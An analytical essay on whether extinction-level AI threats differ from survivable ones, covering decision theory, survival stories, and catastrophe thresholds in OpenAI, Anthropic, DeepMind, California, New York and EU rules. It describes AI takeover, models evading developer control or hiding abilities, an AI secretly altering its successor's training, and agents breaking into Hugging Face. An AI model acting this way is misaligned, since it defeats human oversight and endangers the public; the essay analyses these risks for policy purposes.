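Alexandrie and Eden grant that future people count equally but question whether the population would recover from a smaller disaster. If a war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have about the same wealth and wages as before. In standard economic models, survivors would have no reason to have larger families, and the population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been. The population recovers fully in the Malthusian model, where fewer people means more land and resources per person, but economists generally consider that model irrelevant to modern fertility.

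This objection could reverse the ranking of A and D. If each disaster permanently reduced the population by the share it killed, A would remain about five times worse than D however large F was, because A would destroy more of the future on average. But this assumes that people's decisions about children would follow the same pattern for thousands of years, which is a strong assumption.

### Tiny probabilities and unreliable estimates

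A large enough F can make up for almost any low probability. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, defines *recklessness* as the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit is always better than a smaller benefit for certain. Someone who accepted recklessness might let a million people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a vast future civilisation. Rejecting it is also difficult, because Beckstead and Thomas present it as one part of a trilemma.

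The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the probabilities themselves. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he imagines a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. The stakes would be enormous, but nobody should give this story a 1% chance merely because it is possible. People can invent countless incompatible stories about the future, and most of them must have minuscule probabilities, so anyone who gives one a substantial probability needs evidence for it.

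Thorstad was criticising the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. Chappell is right that a 1% chance would make the stakes high on average, but this calculation does not show that the chance is 1%.

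Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, deny that work on AI safety depends on such tiny probabilities. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

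If that catastrophe would have killed everyone, the spending would save 82,000 people alive today on average, at about $12,000 each. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000. At this lower bound, the AI spending would be the better choice only if F exceeded about 12 billion, which is far from astronomical. But the 1-in-100,000 figure is a judgement, and a tenfold error in it would change the answer. Likewise, if the true probability of threat D were a tenth of the estimate, the break-even value of F would rise from 37 billion to about 500 billion.

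Wilkinson raises a deeper problem in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, which is that the possible values of the future may be so extreme that they have no average. The formula would then have no value for F, and expected value alone could not show that any real choice was better than another.

### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Greenblatt writes in the Redwood Research notes that people should probably act much the same whether an AI takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Humanity would lose power either way, and the future would probably be much worse.

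This depends on how much of the future's value a survivable takeover would destroy. If it would destroy 95%, raising the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% would increase the average loss only from 95.5% to 99.5%. If it would destroy nothing because people could flourish under AI rule, the same change would increase the average loss from 10% to 90%. Greenblatt's claim therefore fails for anyone who would be content with comfortable disempowerment, or who cares mainly about people alive today.

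It can also fail when people choose between safety measures. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Better defences against pandemics might be one example. Such measures are worth much more if the people they save would survive the eventual takeover.

Vermeer makes a different argument in Scientific American. Responsible AI development would reduce lesser but more certain harms as well as the risk of extinction, so people should fund AI safety research even if they doubt that AI could kill everyone. Much of this is true. A company that stops its AI agents from breaking into other firms' computers prevents a present harm and also makes an AI takeover harder. Preparing for pandemics reduces the danger from both mild and extremely lethal diseases.

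But the overlap is only partial, so someone with a limited budget still has to choose which work to fund. Securing a water company's control systems would do little against an AI that already ruled the planet, and studying how a superintelligence might hide its goals will not protect the water supply this year.

The overlap is smallest for proposals to stop AI development. Vermeer opposes stopping because people care about AI's benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Giving up those benefits might be reasonable to avoid a likely extinction, but would be hard to justify if the worst outcome were a series of survivable cyberattacks. Vermeer instead recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe.

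### Prevention, response and resilience

A threat's conditional lethality also affects which kinds of work are useful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish *prevention*, which stops a catastrophe from starting, *response*, which stops it from becoming global, and *resilience*, which keeps some people alive if it does. In their formula for the probability of extinction, p = c × g × e, prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. Halving any of these factors halves p, so they recommend asking which one can be halved the most times with the available money.

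Suppose a programme of underground shelters reduces e by two percentage points. Against a virus that has a 4% chance of killing everyone once it becomes global, e falls to 2%, and the probability of extinction halves. Against a hostile AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone, e falls to 97%, and the probability of extinction drops by about a fiftieth. To halve the probability of extinction from the AI, the shelters would have to protect some people about half the time from an AI that was looking for them.

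Resilience measures such as shelters are worth little against a certainly fatal threat, because a threat that shelters gave people a good chance of surviving would not be certainly fatal. Money is usually better spent on preventing such a threat or stopping it while it is still small.

Even that may be difficult. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Nobody would know in advance which system to fear, and a single leap in ability might leave little time to respond.

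Resilience is much more useful against dangers that do not pursue survivors. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several natural disasters. No place is resilient against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need international trade. Isolation and the ability to grow enough food help in many scenarios. Additional shelters may help less, because submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

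Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all three kinds of work, because the cheapest improvements in each soon run out. Spreading the budget also makes sense when planners don't know how lethal a threat would be. A planner who was sure that nobody could survive it would have much less reason to build shelters.

### Survivable disasters as warnings

A survivable disaster can weaken the defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a terrorist attack at one airport, after which diverted planes crowded another and two of them collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

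But a disaster can also persuade people to act. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI, each of which favours different work.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists cannot build extremely powerful AI | Reducing lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans such AI | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
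| Alignment | The AI's goals lead it to spare people | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Monitoring AI and preventing accidents |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about each story can therefore produce very large disagreements about the overall risk. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, so these are not probabilities that everyone dies.

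Oversight and a ban conflict in the table, because oversight requires people to prevent accidents, while a ban might depend on one happening. In what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the Crucial Scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and developers build a stronger AI that gets past the technology and destroys humanity. The three philosophers suggest that some safety work should aim at *accident leveraging*, which means making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban.

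An accident is more likely to have that effect if it is large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to dismiss as a fault that engineers can fix. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to happen. The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly the work of AI agents, but it killed nobody, and a developer could treat it as a fault to correct.

If the city had 100,000 people, its destruction would save more lives in expectation than it took, even with F at zero, provided it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than one in 82,000. It can look alarmingly easy to claim a reduction of that size for almost any disaster. Someone else could claim that losing the city would start an AI arms race and make extinction more likely. Both claims need the evidence Thorstad demands, whereas the deaths in the city would be certain.

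Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that the effect is hard to estimate and do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. They point out that a near miss might be enough to cause a ban. A company that stopped a disaster and published how close it had come could provide the warning without the deaths. There is still a conflict over regulation. People who rely on accident leveraging may prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring a licence before release, because licensing would probably prevent more of the accidents.

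### When safety measures might backfire

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further and argue that safety measures could themselves be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but the chalk would help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. An onlooker should therefore refuse.

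The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. The argument is most worrying if an early failure would be survivable and a late one would kill everyone.

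Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators and shutdown switches. Near-perfect safety also requires far more precision than causing damage does. Even if safety measures were usually strong enough, one brief lapse could be disastrous.

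Other critics reject the second premise. They propose *mitigation*, which limits the damage from a failure, as a net under the cliff would. The three philosophers reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that nothing can bring back the dead. But they concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher and slow her fall if she slipped, so a fall from higher up might do less harm.

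*Holists* object that the argument concentrates on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save the village, even though the first attack would then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that AI disasters are less certain than these attacks, and that an early disaster might affect whether later ones happen.

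Some holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure. The philosophers reply that if it is wrong to help with one climb, it is wrong to help with every climb. This reply is weak because it assumes that the climber learns nothing from falling.

Their argument also fits awkwardly with *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne co-wrote. If larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban, a safety measure that delays the first accident and makes it larger could also make a ban more likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call a strong version of this hope "somewhat naive" but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

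The third premise is probably true of some safety measures and false of others. Making an AI agent reliable enough for companies to trust it with power stations resembles giving the climber chalk. A test that leads a company not to release a dangerous model does the opposite, at least for that model. Other cases are harder to judge. A monitoring system might catch an AI before it does serious damage, but it might also reassure investors and so help developers build a more powerful AI sooner.

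## Where companies and laws set their thresholds

Companies and governments cannot work out the expected loss each time someone trains a new model, so they write rules in advance. Most of these rules specify, in some form, how much harm counts and how credible the route to that harm must be. None of the rules described here is limited to threats that would kill everyone.

Companies wrote their rules before lawmakers did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical policy sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

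### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, lists the dangerous capabilities that the company measures in its models before release. OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluations of a model can show how close it is to making that harm possible.
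3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each of three capabilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

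OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail its tests for tracking on a second list, for research. One is an AI system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI judged that its account of how this would cause harm was not yet mature enough to justify tracking. Nuclear weapons are also on the research list despite their severity, partly because outsiders cannot fully study their development without classified information.

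OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk. The 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't mention existential risk, though extinction would obviously exceed its threshold of thousands of deaths.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, sets no general threshold for the number of deaths. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately adopts no legal definition of the term. Some of the policy's thresholds are more specific. The one for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19, which killed millions.

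The threshold for misalignment is unusual. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. It applies if it is "plausible" that such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. For example, an AI system working inside Anthropic might secretly alter how the company trains its successor. An assessor does not have to show that the system is inclined to do this, or describe the later catastrophe.

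Crossing the threshold has limited consequences, however. Anthropic recommends that every developer that crosses it make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It firmly plans to publish reports on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

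Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, addresses "severe risks" from highly capable models. Its *Critical Capability Levels* mark the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The definition contains no number. In the September 2025 edition, the company set these levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to harm, a method close to OpenAI's test of plausibility. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the 2026 edition an improvement but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

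### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. "Foreseeable" means roughly that a reasonable person could anticipate the harm, and "material" excludes trivial risks.

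The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature set the amount of harm but left companies to decide which abilities could lead to it. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify those abilities. OpenAI therefore has two sets of rules. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. This framework uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion but omits the serious injuries that count under California's law. When announcing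 it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined *critical harm* as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If someone else used the model to cause the harm, the developer was responsible only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Before either state's bill became law, Fitzgerald described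 both in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* as aimed at harm involving "dozens of casualties".

The European Union defines its threshold by kinds of danger rather than a number of deaths. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk is one that arises from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

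### Proposals to let the US government block a model

California's law mainly requires companies to assess and disclose their risks. Three major proposals in Congress, none of them law, would go further by letting the federal government block dangerous models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

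How much the government would have to prove matters as much as the definition of danger. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government presumably would not have to show that a disaster was coming. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress would require far more proof. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. A foreseeable danger that was still years away might not meet that standard.

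### How far the thresholds lie below extinction

| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Money | How credible the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI can identify a causal pathway |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Foreseeable and material |
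| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | No general figure | No general figure | Depends on the threshold; "plausible" for sabotage by AI |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | No figure in the definition | No figure in the definition | The model "may" pose a heightened risk |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Foreseeable and material |
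| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Reasonably foreseeable, if another person causes the harm |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, July 2025 | No figure in the definition | No figure in the definition | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |

California's threshold of 50 people is about one in 164 million of the world's population. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at 10% of humanity, about 16 million times as many people. A disaster has to meet only one of a rule's two thresholds, human or financial, so it can qualify without killing anyone. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned about, which might do billions of dollars of damage, could pass California's financial threshold but would probably fall short of OpenAI's.

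All these figures are minimums, so a threat that would kill everyone meets every severity threshold. If a rule excludes such a threat, it must be for another reason, usually that the rule requires a credible or measurable route to harm.

The rules also do little to distinguish smaller threats from larger ones. Suppose one model creates a 1% chance of an accident that kills 60 people, and another creates a 0.1% chance of extinction. The expected deaths are 0.6 for the first and 8.2 million for the second. California's law classes both risks as "catastrophic" if they are foreseeable and material. OpenAI's two thresholds separate threats a little more, since its Critical threshold for biology concerns weapons that could cause millions of deaths, but that is still far from extinction.

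### Reasons for low thresholds and a known route

Companies can gather evidence about a specific way a model could cause harm. OpenAI, for example, checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by testing what it can contribute at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. As critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have pointed out, no comparable test exists for whether a model could kill everyone by an unknown method.

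Low thresholds are also easier to enforce. A court can count deaths and estimate damage, and judges have long experience deciding what a company should have foreseen. If a law applied only to threats to the whole species, a company could dispute almost any case, and no past disaster would help a judge decide it.

Safety measures cost money, which is another reason to ask for evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. A company that took every imaginable danger equally seriously would have to pay such costs for all its models, including harmless ones.

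The best argument for low thresholds is that they let people act early. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not have to wait for a disaster or show that Astra could end civilisation. It had already paused its largest training run in August, when it suspected that Astra might reach the threshold and after another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face.

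If abilities grow gradually, an AI able to kill everyone will probably have crossed many lower thresholds first. This is less reassuring if a model's abilities jump between tests or if the model can hide them.

### What the rules can miss

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on a company's estimate of danger fail when the estimate is too low. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

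A rule can also leave out a capability that harms nobody directly but makes other harms possible. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. RAND's study lists persuasion among the capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction, which is a reason to agree with thezvi. OpenAI's legal framework does cover harmful manipulation, along with the other three risks in the European code, but OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory.

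Some of these thresholds also miss slow losses. California's law counts harm from a single incident, so it might never apply to a society that gradually handed its decisions to AI systems. OpenAI's fifth test would cover a slow harm that nobody could repair, but its severity test counts only deaths, injuries and money. A future in which people lived comfortably but had lost all influence over what happened next would not reach the threshold. Anthropic's looser definition, which includes existential threats, covers this outcome better but is harder to check.

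A company can also recognise a danger and do too little about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards must provide.

A threshold based on human oversight instead of harm can cover dangers even when nobody knows how they would come about. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes one such proposal, published on 30 November, in which OpenAI suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before exceeding each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, so nobody would need to explain how an unmonitored model might kill people. It is difficult to decide which models the limit applies to. One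 of the tests OpenAI proposed is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model can guess what comes next in a text. It is easy to calculate but only indirectly related to danger.

### An attack that kills a hundred people

Suppose someone with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make a known chemical weapon and kills exactly 100 people. The death toll exceeds California's threshold, and the attack would count if the model gave expert-level help that was not already publicly available. The toll also meets the threshold in New York's June 2025 text. An earlier draft of California's bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, so the attack would have met that threshold only if at least one other person was seriously injured. In Europe, the number of deaths would not matter, because chemical attacks are one of the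 four named risks.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a hundred deaths are too few to count as severe harm. A model that helped cause them with a chemical or biological weapon would still be covered, because helping a novice make a known weapon of either kind is enough to reach the High threshold. Anthropic has a similar threshold. Both companies consider what a model could do, and a model that helped kill 100 people might help someone else kill thousands.

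The result changes if the same person directs an AI model in a cyberattack on hospitals that also kills 100 people. California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so one that a person closely supervised might not count. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks could still apply, because that threshold depends on how much of the work the model can automate.

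### A loss of control that nobody can explain

Suppose a researcher predicts that a company's next model will escape human control and kill everyone, but cannot say how. The harm would be large enough for every rule in the table, but whether the rules apply depends on how the researcher expects the model to become dangerous.

If the researcher expects the model to improve itself rapidly, OpenAI already tracks that danger. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold is several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. OpenAI cites the risk of losing control as a reason for concern but does not specify how this would harm people, so its demand for a causal pathway is less strict in practice than it sounds. If the researcher expects the model to escape by some other route, the danger probably belongs on OpenAI's research list. OpenAI would study the danger but would not routinely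 measure it as a separate risk. It would have to strengthen its safeguards if it found that an otherwise dangerous model could undermine them.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage suits the prediction better because it doesn't require a motive or a description of the final disaster. The researcher would still need evidence that the model had enough access and skill to carry out the sabotage. As long as models clearly lack those abilities, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple argument that they are safe.

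Companies that sign the European code must assess the risk of loss of control even if no one can explain how it would kill people. In its legal framework, OpenAI assesses this risk using three tiers of ability. A model is in the highest tier if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. Researchers can test for such abilities without knowing what the model would do with them. OpenAI says most of these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

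California's law lists evading a developer's control as a kind of incident, but only if it creates a foreseeable risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in losses. A company could argue that a harm isn't foreseeable if nobody can describe it. The researcher could reply that the loss of control is foreseeable even if its consequences are not, but would still have to explain why those consequences would probably include deaths. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the researcher would also have to persuade a court that the danger was imminent, which would be very difficult before the model had shown any sign of trying to escape.
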